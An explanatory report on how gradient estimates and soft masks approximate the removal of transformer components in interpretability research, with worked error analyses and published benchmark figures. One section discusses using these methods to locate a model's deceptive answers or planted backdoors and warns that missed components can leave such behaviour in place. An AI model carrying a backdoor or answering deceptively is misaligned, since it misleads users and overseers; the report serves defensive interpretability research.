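# How Gradients and Soft Masks Misrepresent the Removal of Neural Network Components

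## What is removed, and what does a relaxation put in its place?

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour through its internal parts. In a basic experiment called removal, or ablation, researchers switch off one part of a trained network, run it again on the same input and measure how the output changes. A large change is evidence that the network was using the part. Modern networks have so many parts that testing each one takes a great deal of computing time, so researchers often use a substitute. They calculate how strongly the output would respond to a very slight weakening of each part (a gradient), or they give every part an adjustable strength and let an optimisation procedure set it (a soft mask). Both methods are relaxations, meaning that they replace an on-or-off choice with a continuous one. Relaxations are fast and often useful, but their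 results do not always agree with those of actual removal.

### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, at each token's position, carries a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, from the first layer to the last. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes each component as reading from the stream and adding its output back to it. The final state of the stream yields one score, or logit, for every possible next token, and the logits determine the probability of each token.

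Attention heads move information between positions, so the stream at the end of a sentence can receive information about a name near the beginning. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks work on one position at a time and consist of neurons that each compute a single number. GPT-2 small, an old and much-studied OpenAI model, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, or 144 in all. Models have far more neurons than heads. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) works with up to 14,336 neurons in a single layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B.

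Because every component adds to the same stream, a late head's input contains the outputs of all earlier components. Researchers call the path from an earlier component to a later one that reads its output a connection, or edge, and can cut one while leaving the others intact. Some prefer units that are not built into the architecture, so they train a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that re-expresses an internal vector as a combination of many learned features, only a few of them active at a time. Whether these features are better units than neurons is still unresolved. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, found them no better than the vector's plain dimensions for locating a task's variables. In this report, "component" can mean a head, a neuron, a connection, a feature or a piece of a weight matrix.

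### One number to watch

Researchers measure the effect of a removal with a metric, a single number computed from the model's output. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) provides the standard example. It tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. One says that Mary and John went to a store and ends with "John gave a drink to", so the right continuation is "Mary". The main metric was the logit difference, which is the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. It averaged 3.56 over 100,000 such sentences, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

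Taking the difference between the two names' logits is meant to isolate the model's choice between them. Nanda points out in *Attribution Patching* that the parts of the network that recognise that a name should come next ought to raise both logits equally, so their contribution cancels. Other studies use the log-probability of the correct token or, in safety work, the share of attacks that succeed. A component can matter a great deal for one of these measures and hardly at all for another.

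### Removal as a move between corners

Suppose a network has N components. Give component i a multiplier mᵢ, write aᵢ for its ordinary output and rᵢ for whatever stands in for that output after a removal, and let the rest of the network receive

mᵢ·aᵢ + (1 − mᵢ)·rᵢ

The component is intact when mᵢ = 1 and removed when mᵢ = 0. The metric is then a function F(m) of the mask m, the list of all the multipliers. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019) used such masks, with zero as the replacement, to switch off attention heads one at a time in a translation model. Of the 96 heads in one part of that model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed, and in half of those cases the translations improved.

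With two components, the possible masks fill a square. The corner (1, 1) is the full network, (0, 1) and (1, 0) are the two single removals, and (0, 0) has lost both components. With N components, the masks fill an N-dimensional cube with 2ᴺ corners, which is about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small. Measuring the effect of a real removal means comparing the values of F at corners. A mask such as (0.7, 1) lies between corners and describes a network in which one component is weakened but none is removed. Relaxations use the behavior of F at these intermediate points, or its slope at the full-network corner. In general, neither determines the value of F at any other corner.

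Researchers must also choose the replacement value rᵢ, and their choice can change the measured effect. The simplest option is zero. Another is the component's mean output over a reference set. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same template but with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and discards the information about who is who. Researchers can also take the component's value from one other input that they choose, or optimise a constant.

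Activation patching replaces a component's activation with its value from another input. Makou and colleagues describe it as three runs. The network first processes the original, or clean, prompt, and then a contrasting prompt with a different correct answer, such as one in which Mary rather than John hands over the drink. In the third run, the researcher repeats one of the first two with a single component's activation taken from the other, and everything downstream is recomputed. Putting the contrasting value into the clean run is a removal, and it tests whether the behaviour needs the component. Researchers also put the clean value into the contrasting run to test whether the component is enough to restore the original answer.

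### Circuits, and two ways to test them

Most behaviours involve more than one component. A circuit is a subset of components and connections that a researcher claims carries out a task. As a mask, it is one corner of the cube, with ones for its members and zeros for everything else. F(C) is the metric when circuit C runs alone, and F(M) is the metric for the full model.

Faithfulness measures how closely the circuit alone reproduces the full model. Wang and colleagues proposed a circuit of 26 heads for the two-names task. When they replaced the outputs of all other heads with means, leaving the MLP blocks in place, the logit difference fell by 0.46 from its original 3.56, so the circuit retained 87% of the model's performance. Mueller and colleagues use a ratio that also takes account of what the network does with everything removed, F(∅):

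faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

A circuit that does no better than the emptied network then scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half of the mechanism. Suppose two separate routes through the network can each produce the answer, and the metric is 3.5 if at least one route is present and 0 if both are missing. A circuit with only one route is perfectly faithful, but deleting it from the network leaves the metric at 3.5 because the other route remains. The circuit is therefore incomplete. A complete circuit includes every part that can carry out the task, so removing it destroys the behaviour. Wang and colleagues defined completeness more strictly. They required the circuit and the model to perform alike after any subset of the circuit was removed from both, and a targeted search for subsets that broke this requirement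 found gaps as large as 3.09. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) instead deleted the whole circuit and measured what was left, because nobody can check every subset and a sample may mislead.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports very small circuits in models trained to have few non-zero weights. These circuits are sufficient for their tasks, and deleting them severely impairs performance.

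### What the exact answer costs

A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output. Activation patching needs a separate forward pass for every head on every prompt. In a model with 1,000 heads, testing 100 prompts takes 100,000 passes, plus 200 more to record the activations on each prompt and its contrasting partner.

A backward pass computes the gradient, which is the slope of the metric with respect to every activation at once. Nanda estimates that it takes about as much compute as two forward passes. Estimating the effects of all 1,000 heads then takes two forward passes and one backward pass per prompt, or the equivalent of 400 forward passes for the whole set of prompts. Testing each head separately would take about 250 times as much compute. At one second per forward pass, the gradient estimate takes less than seven minutes, compared with 28 hours for the separate tests.

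Gradients save more computation when the tests are more fine-grained. Nanda estimated a 30,000-fold saving for testing every head of GPT-2 XL at every position of a 100-token prompt. Testing joint removals exactly takes even more computation, since 1,000 heads form 499,500 pairs and testing all of them on 100 prompts would take about 50 million patched passes. Mueller and colleagues found the exact method intractable on their larger models even for single connections.

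Nanda therefore recommends using the gradient to generate hypotheses. This means ranking every component by its gradient estimate, which takes little compute, and then checking the highest-ranked ones by real patching. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, describe this as ordinary practice, with direct interventions reserved for a short list of components.

### Four relaxations

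**Gradient scores.** Differentiating F with respect to mᵢ at the intact corner gives (aᵢ − rᵢ)·∂F/∂aᵢ, by the chain rule. A removal takes mᵢ from 1 down to 0, so the straight-line estimate of its effect is

(rᵢ − aᵢ)·∂F/∂aᵢ

When rᵢ comes from a contrasting prompt, this is attribution patching, which *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) also writes as a difference of activations times a gradient. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the clean prompt and −1 on the contrasting one, and the slope of the metric at the clean activation is 0.4. The estimated effect is −3 × 0.4 = −1.2. The true effect could be close to that, close to zero, or several times larger, because F can curve anywhere between the two values and the gradient gives only its slope at the clean one.

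Engineers who prune a network to make it smaller or faster need to know which parts it can do without. Michel and colleagues scored each head by the slope of the loss (the network's training error) with respect to the head's mask, taking the absolute value on each example before averaging so that positive and negative slopes would not cancel. Their mask took only the values 0 and 1, so the slope is defined only if the mask can vary continuously between them. *Interpreting and Exploiting Functional Specialization in Multi-Head Attention under Multi-task Learning* (2023) makes this step explicit by letting the same mask take any value from 0 to 1. Because of the absolute value, the score does not distinguish a head whose removal would hurt from one whose removal would help. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (2022) nonetheless applied a score of this type to a 66-billion-parameter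 model, and *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025) builds a newer pruning criterion on it.

**Soft masks.** An optimiser adjusts all the multipliers together. *SafeSeek* (Yu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the usual recipe, in which each multiplier is a sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1. Training rewards masks that keep the network's output close to the original while making the multipliers small. Unlike a gradient at one corner, this accounts for how components act in combination. But the search moves through the interior of the cube, and a circuit is a corner, so the multipliers have to be rounded to 0 or 1. *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) learns a probability distribution over masks and applies a hard threshold at the end. Yu and colleagues regard late rounding as a mismatch between training and testing, so they round on every forward pass during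 training and keep the continuous values only for the gradient.

**Steering strengths.** Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's activations, multiplied by an adjustable strength. If an activation has size c along the direction, a strength of α changes it to c + α. Removal to zero requires α = −c, but c varies from token to token. A fixed strength of −2 changes a 4 to a 2, which removes half of it, and changes a 1 to a −1, which corresponds to a multiplier of −1 and lies outside the cube. The same strength can therefore fall short of removal at one token and overshoot it at the next. Mueller and colleagues note that "activation patching" can include steering activations to values outside their normal range, so the terminology does not always distinguish steering from removal.

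### Claims about removal

Safety arguments often depend on claims about where a capability is located or whether the network still has it, such as the claim that a small set of heads produces a model's deceptive answers, or that a model can no longer help with a dangerous task because its developers found and deleted the parts responsible. Both claims concern corners of the cube. Saying that a capability is located in C implies that C alone can exhibit it and that the network without C cannot, while saying that it is gone implies that nothing left in the network can take over.

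The search for evidence tends to begin with a relaxation. *The Point of No Return* (2026), which studies the point at which a model's reasoning commits to deception, ranks attention heads with a gradient estimate before patching them. Yu and colleagues used trained masks to look for the parts of a model that carry a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker plants in training and a trigger sets off. They then removed those parts to see whether the behaviour stopped. Both studies followed the relaxation with a real intervention, which is how Nanda meant the faster method to be used.

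The follow-up patching test catches false positives much better than false negatives. Patching a high-scoring component shows whether it matters, but a component that matters and scores near zero never reaches the short list, so nobody patches it. Nanda therefore considers false negatives the more serious failure in a screening method. When the goal is to delete a capability, a false negative leaves a working part of it in the model.

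## Why can a gradient misjudge a removal?

A gradient estimate treats the slope of the metric as constant from a component's ordinary activation to its replacement value. The slope usually changes, and the size of the error depends on how much it changes.

### The estimate as the first term of a series

Let a again be a component's ordinary activation and r its replacement, and write δ = r − a for the change. For a given prompt, the metric is then a function F of this one activation. Taylor's theorem, a standard result of calculus, expands its value after the removal:

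F(a + δ) = F(a) + ∇F·δ + ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

Here ∇F is the gradient at a, so ∇F·δ is the attribution-patching estimate. Older pruning scores are based on the same term. The last two terms are the error. Zhang and Wang build their analysis on this decomposition. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives. Each entry is the rate at which the slope with respect to one number in the activation changes as another number increases. Multiplying H by δ on both sides gives a single number, which measures how fast the slope along the patch is changing at the start. A neuron's activation is only one number, so H is the ordinary second derivative and the Hessian term becomes ½F″(a)δ².

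The remainder Φ(δ) exists because the curvature can change on the way to r. Its size is at most L₃‖δ‖³/6, where ‖δ‖ is the length of the change and L₃ bounds how fast the curvature varies along the path. Large replacements are riskier than small ones because doubling δ doubles the estimate but increases the quadratic error fourfold and the bound on the remainder eightfold.

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the quadratic term accounts for the whole error. An attention head multiplies a query by a key, and both can depend on the same input. Suppose the input x is 3, the query is 4x = 12 and the key is 5x = 15, so the product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180. The slope at x = 3 is 4 × 15 + 5 × 12 = 120, so the estimated drop is 120 × 3 = 360, twice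 the real one. The estimate adds the input's effect through the query, with the key held at 15, to its effect through the key, with the query held at 12, whereas a real removal lowers both together. The product equals 20x², so its second derivative is 40 and the quadratic term is ½ × 40 × 3² = 180, which is exactly the excess.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) prove in *Whose Effect Is It?* that a gradient taken at the midpoint of the patch has no second-order error, only a third-order one. In the example, the slope at 1.5 is 60, and 60 × 3 gives the correct 180. But each component has its own midpoint, so each would need its own forward and backward pass, while patching it exactly needs only a forward pass.

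When the error is larger than the estimate and has the opposite sign, the estimate has the wrong sign. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) reports such a reversal in π0.5, a model that controls robots from images and written instructions. For one type of altered input, attribution patching gave the largest positive effect of any type, while activation patching gave a negative effect. Across all comparisons in that model, the two methods' results were not significantly correlated (r = 0.089).

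### Saturation

The best-known failure comes from functions that are nearly flat over part of their range, such as the softmax in attention. An attention head gives each position a score, the product of a query and a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If only one score varies, its weight is sigmoid(s), where s measures how far the score is above the combined level of the others. This curve is steep around s = 0 and almost flat, or "saturated", where the weight is close to 0 or 1.

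At s = 6 the weight is 0.9975 and the slope is about 0.0025. If a patch moves s to −6, the estimated drop in the weight is 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, but the weight actually falls from 0.9975 to 0.0025. That drop of 0.995 is about 34 times as large as the estimate. If the same step of −12 starts at s = 0, where the weight is 0.5 and the slope is 0.25, the estimated drop is 3. This is impossible because the weight cannot fall below zero, and the actual drop is 0.5. The table adds two of the refinements that the Taylor series suggests.

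| Movement of s | Gradient at the start | Gradient plus second-order term | Gradient at the midpoint | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.03 | −0.21 | −3.00 | −0.995 |
| 0 to −12 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −0.03 | −0.50 |

None of the estimates is close. In the first row, the second-order term recovers only a fifth of the change because the curve bends mostly far from the starting point. In the second row, that term is zero because the sigmoid has no curvature at s = 0, so the remainder accounts for the entire error. The cubic limit holds here, but it allows an error of up to 36 on a quantity that cannot exceed 1.

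The failure in the first row is more harmful, because an underestimate by a factor of 34 can keep an important query or key off the short list for real patching. Nanda expected this failure, predicting that attribution patching would work badly on circuits that depend on a few attention weights close to 0 or 1.

Neurons saturate too. GELU, the activation function in GPT-2, is almost flat for strongly negative inputs. At an input of −3 its slope is about −0.012, so a patch that raises the input to 3 has an estimated effect of −0.07 on the neuron's output, while the real effect is +3. The metric can also have a flat region, since the log-probability of a token hardly responds to small changes when the model already gives that token a probability near 1. The logit difference avoids this second problem because it is linear in the final logits.

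### Cancellation

An estimate can also fail when no function between the component and the output is near saturation. A component usually affects the output both directly, through what it adds to the final residual stream, and indirectly, through later components that take its output as input. The gradient is the sum of the slopes along all these routes.

Suppose that replacing a head's output lowers the logit difference by 10 through the direct route, and that the response of later layers raises it by 9. The real effect is −1. If the gradient is exact for the direct route but overestimates the later layers' response by 11%, which would normally count as a good approximation, the estimate is −10 + 9.99 = −0.01. This is a hundred times too small, because the two large effects nearly cancel and the error of 0.99 is almost as large as the difference between them.

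Edin and colleagues describe a related cancellation inside the softmax. For a position j, the slope of the output with respect to its attention score is

sⱼ · Σₖ sₖ(gⱼ − gₖ)

where the s are attention weights and each g is the slope of the output with respect to one weight. If a head divides its attention equally between two positions that carry the same information, their g values are equal and the slope is zero. Raising one score simply takes weight from a position that supplies the same thing. In this case, though, the gradient is right about a single removal. Suppressing either score alone really does leave the output unchanged, because the softmax moves the weight to the other position, and only suppressing both has an effect. Edin and colleagues' objection therefore applies equally to exact patching of one score at a time.

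### AtP* and its two repairs

Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) identified saturation and cancellation as the two main sources of false negatives and proposed a repair for each, calling the repaired method AtP*. They worked at Google DeepMind and used Pythia models of 410 million to 12 billion parameters. They split attention heads more finely than most studies do, treating each head's query, key, value and output at every token position as a separate component. In other tests, the components were individual neurons.

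In Pythia-12B, on a prompt asking for Barcelona's country with Beijing as the contrasting city, many components with large real effects ranked low by their gradient estimates. Most of these were queries and keys, and many changed an attention weight by a large amount when replaced, as expected with saturation. Nanda had earlier found that the gradient was a good approximation for queries and keys in GPT-2 small on the two-names task. Both results can be right, because the failure depends on which attention weights are saturated on the prompts used.

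The first repair calculates the softmax step exactly. For a query, it computes the attention weights using the query from the contrasting prompt and the keys from the clean prompt. It then multiplies the true change in each weight by the slope of the metric with respect to that weight. In the sigmoid example, this replaces the estimated drop of 0.03 with the true drop of 0.995. Only the effect of the attention weight on the metric is still approximated linearly. Patching a key changes one score for each query that attends to it, and the other weights keep their proportions to one another, so a single sigmoid calculation gives the new weights. With this shortcut, repairing all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes.

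The second repair, GradDrop, breaks up cancellations. It sets the gradient through one layer's output to zero, recalculates every estimate, and repeats this for each layer. A component's score is the average absolute value of these estimates, with a small adjustment for the component's own layer.

Suppose the head with a direct effect of −10 and an estimated indirect effect of 9.99 is in a 12-layer model, and its whole indirect route runs through one other layer. Dropping that layer leaves an estimate of size 10. Dropping the head's own layer leaves 0, and dropping any of the other ten leaves 0.01. The sum is 10.1, and dividing by 11 gives a score of about 0.92, compared with 0.01 before. This is close to the real effect of size 1 only by coincidence, since the same head in a 48-layer model would score about 0.22. But either score is high enough for the head to be noticed, which is all the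 repair needs to achieve. The repair requires one extra backward pass per layer.

To check whether cancellation explained the neurons that GradDrop had rescued, Kramár and colleagues divided each neuron's direct effect by its total effect. A ratio well above 1 means that indirect routes undo most of the direct effect. The three worst cases had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components with any direct effect. The first two fit the explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes.

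Cancellation was also sensitive to the exact prompt, and averaging over many prompts reduced the benefit of GradDrop. For averages, Kramár and colleagues therefore recommended only the softmax repair for attention components and the unmodified gradient for neurons. They evaluated only rankings, and did not count false positives or test how closely estimated effects matched the size of real ones. Later work on finding circuits, including *EAP-GP* (2025), has continued to look for remedies for saturation.

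### Curvature at the component or downstream?

In a June 2026 analysis, Zhang and Wang argue instead that the main error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, and that curvature at the patched component matters little. They therefore consider earlier repairs such as AtP* structurally incomplete. Their main evidence concerns neurons patched before the activation function. If z is the neuron's input and f(z) its output, the local curvature is f″(z), but the error depends on the curvature of the entire path from z to the metric. Across three model families, this network-level curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the local curvature, and the correlation between the two was 0.04. Correcting the estimates with ½f″(z)δ², where δ is the change in z, produced errors above 750%, worse than making no correction.

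These figures are weaker evidence than they appear. Write G for the metric as a function of the neuron's output. By the chain rule, the network-level curvature is

G′·f″(z) + G″·f′(z)²

The first product comes from the neuron's activation function and the second from the network downstream. Zhang and Wang's comparison uses f″(z) without the factor G′, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. That slope differs from neuron to neuron and can have either sign. Even if everything after the neuron were linear, so that G″ was zero and all the curvature was local, f″(z) alone could correlate poorly with the total and would make a bad correction. A linear path adds no curvature of its own, so a mostly linear downstream path would leave the activation function as the main source of curvature. Zhang and Wang instead reason that local curvature should count for little because most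 of the downstream path is linear.

Another of Zhang and Wang's measurements separates the two sources of error better. Researchers can patch a neuron just before or just after its activation function. Kramár and colleagues point out that this choice doesn't affect the real intervention, because the neuron sends the same value onward either way. It does affect the gradient estimate, which has to approximate the activation function only when the patch comes before it. For this reason, Kramár and colleagues patched their own neurons after the activation function. Zhang and Wang's median error in Pythia-410M was 35.2% before the activation function and 4.3% after it. In Pythia-2.8B, the figures were 35.4% and 6.2%. Most of the error for neurons patched at their inputs therefore arises at the activation function.

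Zhang and Wang have a stronger case with attention heads. They patched heads at their outputs, after the softmax. A fixed matrix multiplies the output and the result is added to the residual stream, so the remaining steps inside the head are linear and any curvature must come from later layers. In one of their examples, head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 small on the two-names task, the real effect was 0.765, 4.4 times the estimate of 0.174. The head ranked 7th by real effect but 27th by estimate, so a list of the top 26 heads by estimate, the size of the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed, would have left it out. Zhang and colleagues found that errors of this size were concentrated in few places, with four components accounting for 80% of the total error in a test on GPT-2.

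The first AtP* repair does not help with a case like this, because it recalculates a softmax exactly only when the patch is to that softmax's own query or key. If an early head's output changes a later head's attention, the estimate of that effect still uses the ordinary gradient through the later softmax, which can be misleading if the attention is saturated. That softmax is a downstream nonlinearity when the early head is patched and a local one when the later head's query is patched, so to this extent the two accounts describe one kind of failure from different starting points.

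AtP* is not purely a local method either, because its GradDrop step cuts the routes through later layers that cause cancellation. The cancellation example also fits Zhang and Wang's decomposition. The error of 0.99 on the indirect route is ordinary downstream curvature, and it does serious damage only because the estimate it distorts is 0.01.

Zhang and Wang compared the methods directly, and AtP* reduced the error for head outputs in Pythia-410M only from 4.4% to 2.9%. But the first repair works by recalculating a softmax, and no softmax immediately follows head outputs. They also used a reimplementation in which GradDrop, instead of dropping one layer at a time, suppresses gradients from components whose activation region changes. And they scored the methods on the size of effects, which AtP* was not designed to estimate.

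LayerNorm, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before each layer reads it, is a source of downstream curvature that affects every component. For example, suppose the stream is just two numbers, (1, 0), LayerNorm keeps its length at 1, and a patch replaces it with (0, 1). The real output becomes (0, 1). At the starting point, however, the rescaling cancels any small change along the stream's own direction, so the gradient for that part of the patch is zero and the estimated output is (1, 1). The estimate adds the new content without removing the old. This error is usually minor for a single head, because its output is a small part of the stream and tends to be nearly perpendicular to it. Nanda found that the error ruined estimates for patches of the whole stream, even close to the last layer, where almost everything else is linear.

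The right diagnosis therefore depends on what a researcher removes. Removing a whole head or neuron means replacing its output, which bypasses the component's own nonlinear step, so most of the error comes from downstream, as Zhang and Wang argue. Cutting a connection instead changes what a later component receives. If that input feeds a query or a key, the next step is a softmax, and the saturation that Kramár and colleagues described can make the gradient understate the connection's effect even when everything further downstream is linear.

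## How large are the errors, and what does correcting them cost?

Researchers can measure the error of a gradient estimate by making the real replacement and comparing its effect with the estimate. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, did this for the connections of a small transformer that completes the documentation of Python functions. The estimates explained only about a quarter of the variation in the real effects (R² = 0.27).

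The same kind of estimate still worked well for finding circuits. Syed and colleagues ranked connections by estimated effect and compared the top-ranked ones with circuits that researchers had worked out by hand. On two of three tasks, the ranking recovered the known circuit better than ACDC (Automated Circuit Discovery), a much slower method that tests connections by actually patching them.

### Good circuits from poor estimates

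A method can recover a circuit just by scoring the circuit's connections above all others. Suppose two connections in a circuit have real effects of 1.0 and 0.9, and two outside it have real effects of 0.1 and 0. If a method estimates these effects as 0.3, 3.0, 0.2 and 0.1, the sizes are far off and R² is only 0.31, but both circuit connections still rank above the other two. The comparison with ACDC also judged methods against human-found circuits, which Syed and colleagues acknowledge are imperfect, and a method can match those circuits without estimating real effects accurately.

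The line of best fit between the two sets of scores had a slope of 0.531. Syed and colleagues took this to mean that the gradient makes connections look about twice as important as they are, but scatter is a likelier explanation. The slope of a least-squares line equals the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two spreads. An R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, so the ratio is about 1.02. The estimates were therefore no more spread out than the real effects, but they were often large for the wrong connections.

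The gradient overestimated the most extreme connections. When Syed and colleagues gradually moved those connections towards their replacement values, the metric changed quickly at first and then levelled off. They recommended using the gradient to discard most connections and then running ACDC on the rest, which gave better results on the Python task than the gradient alone.

### Errors in models of up to 9 billion parameters

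Zhang and Wang compared estimates with real patching in seven models from five families, ranging from GPT-2 small (124 million parameters) to Gemma-2-9B. They used three tasks. The first was the two-names task, with one name swapped to make the contrasting prompt. The second gave the model a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" and tested whether it continued with a later year. The third asked for facts. For the second and third tasks, they made the contrasting prompt by replacing one early token with a random one. The metric was the log-probability of the correct next token.

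The main measure, the top-5 relative error, covers only the five components with the largest real effects. It is the average absolute error of the five estimates, divided by the range of the real effects. If the real effects run from −0.2 to 0.8 and the five estimates are off by 0.2 on average, the error is 20%.

Across fourteen combinations of model and task, the uncorrected gradient's error ranged from 7.4% (Gemma-2-2B on years) to 68.7% (Pythia-410M on facts). Every model tested on facts had its largest error on that task, always above 40%. Errors were no smaller in larger models. On facts, the error was 52% in Gemma-2-2B and 61% in Gemma-2-9B.

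The gradient was much more accurate for a typical head, with a median relative error between 4% and 7% in the four models for which Zhang and Wang report it. Components with large effects tend to change more when patched, and the quadratic error grows with the square of the change. The effects of small units are correspondingly easy to estimate. For about 2,500 sparse-autoencoder features in each of two GPT-2 layers, the correlation between estimated and real effects was above 0.999.

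*Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* found that estimated and real effects can also be almost uncorrelated. It fed two robot-control models 10,000 moments from recorded demonstrations and altered the written instructions, for example by swapping "left" and "right" or deleting the text. The metric was the error in the predicted movement. The estimated and real effects of patching a layer had a correlation of 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.089 in π0.5, where the rank correlation was 0.097.

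Instructions with reversed directions caused the worst errors in π0.5. In four layers, the estimates were between 0.0002 and 0.0013, while the real effects were negative and at least 0.05 in size. But leaving these instructions out only raised the correlation to 0.097, so they do not account for the disagreement. The gradient also tended to underestimate the effects of early layers, which pass through more nonlinear steps before reaching the output. The two models differ in several aspects of architecture and training, and the comparison does not show which difference matters. A researcher therefore cannot assume that attribution patching works in a new model because it worked in a similar one.

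### Averaging the gradient along a path

Integrated gradients replaces the single slope at the component's ordinary activation with the average slope at several points on the straight line from that activation to the replacement value. It then multiplies this average by the full change in activation. With enough points, the result approaches the real effect, because integrating the slope along the path gives that effect.

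Integrated gradients is inefficient for a single component because each point, like the midpoint gradient in the previous section, takes more computation than the exact patch. Zhang and Wang estimate that testing the 1,024 heads of Llama-3.1-8B with ten points each would take about 25 GPU-days per task. If a backward pass takes as much computation as two forward passes, exact patching would take a thirtieth of that, or about 20 GPU-hours. For single components, integrated gradients is therefore useful mainly as a check on other approximations.

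Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, made the technique affordable by moving every component at once. Their method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), works as follows:

1. Run the network on the clean and contrasting prompts and record every component's output.
2. Blend the token embeddings, the vectors that represent the two prompts' tokens, in several proportions.
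3. Run the network on each blend and calculate the gradient at the input of every component.
4. Average these gradients and multiply the average by the change in the sending component's output.

With m blends, the score of a connection from component u to component v is

(rᵤ − aᵤ) · (1/m) Σₖ gₖ

where gₖ is the gradient at v's input on the k-th blend. Hanna and colleagues used five blends, so the method takes about five times as long as attribution patching, however many connections the network has. It also works with metrics whose gradient is zero on the clean prompt. One example is the KL divergence, which measures how far the patched network's output probabilities have moved from the original ones. The divergence is at its minimum before any patch, so its slope there is zero and attribution patching gives every component a score of zero.

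However, EAP-IG moves all inputs together, so the gradient at each step reflects a network in which everything else has also changed, and the scores don't estimate the effect of patching one connection alone. On six tasks in GPT-2 small, its scores correlated above 0.8 with real patching effects, always higher than the plain gradient's. But its average error was only slightly smaller, and its ranking of all 32,491 connections matched the real ranking less well than the plain gradient's did. It did better among the top 50 or so. Most connections have effects so close to zero that their order hardly matters, so Hanna and colleagues attribute the method's success to its scores for the few that do matter.

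One of those few, the connection from the input embeddings to the first MLP block, was essential to the circuit for subject-verb agreement, but the plain gradient scored it too low. As a result, circuits built from gradient scores did not reproduce the model's behaviour on that task at all until they contained 1,000 connections. Hanna and colleagues also found that comparing a circuit with a known one, as Syed and colleagues had done, can miss such omissions. The smallest gradient-based circuit with at least 90% of the components in the known two-names circuit had a faithfulness of zero.

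A simpler method averages only the gradients on the clean and contrasting prompts. In Hanna and colleagues' tests, it matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. But it does not always correct saturation. In the sigmoid example from the previous section, where a score moves from 6 to −6, the curve is equally flat at both ends, so averaging the two slopes still gives an estimated change of −0.03, when the actual change is −0.995.

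### Adding the curvature

Zhang and Wang correct the estimate by adding the quadratic term of the Taylor series, ½δᵀHδ. Storing the full matrix of second derivatives, H, would take far too much memory, but the correction needs only its product with the change δ. An ordinary backward pass gives the gradient. The dot product of the gradient and δ is a single number, and differentiating it in a second backward pass gives Hδ. The correction is half the dot product of δ and Hδ.

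When δ is too large for a quadratic approximation, the correction can overshoot. A multi-step version divides the patch into K equal steps and recalculates the gradient and curvature at the start of each. The bound on the remaining error falls in proportion to 1/K², so five steps reduce it to a twenty-fifth. The table shows the results of these methods on the two sigmoid examples, using five points for integrated gradients and five steps for the multi-step correction.

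| Movement of the score | Gradient | One-step correction | Integrated gradients | Multi-step correction | Real change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to −6 | −0.03 | −0.21 | −0.98 | −0.99 | −0.995 |
| 0 to −12 | −3.00 | −3.00 | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.50 |

Zhang and Wang's measurements in real models follow a similar pattern on some tasks but not others. The measurements are top-5 relative errors in percent, with ten points for integrated gradients and five steps for the multi-step correction.

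| Model and task | Gradient | One-step correction | Multi-step correction | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, years | 7.4 | 0.6 | not available | not available |
| GPT-2 small, two names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow to run |
| Pythia-410M, two names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| GPT-2 small, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
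| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7 | 65.6 | 64.4 | 63.9 |

On the two-names task in Pythia-410M, the one-step correction more than doubled the error, from 22.3% to 47.5%. Zhang and Wang attribute the increase to unusually large changes in activation, and using three or more steps prevented it. A researcher who applied the one-step correction without checking any component by real patching would not have known that it made the scores worse.

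The errors that remain after integrated gradients are harder to explain. The method accounts for curvature of every order, so its error should approach zero as the number of points increases. But on the two-names task in Pythia-410M, the error was 17.3% with 10 points and 18.5% with 35. On facts, it was still 64% with 10 points. Either the metric changes very abruptly along these paths, or part of the error has a source other than the straight-line approximation. For example, the estimate and the real patch might not represent exactly the same intervention. The highest figures in Zhang and Wang's study may therefore overstate how much error comes from curvature.

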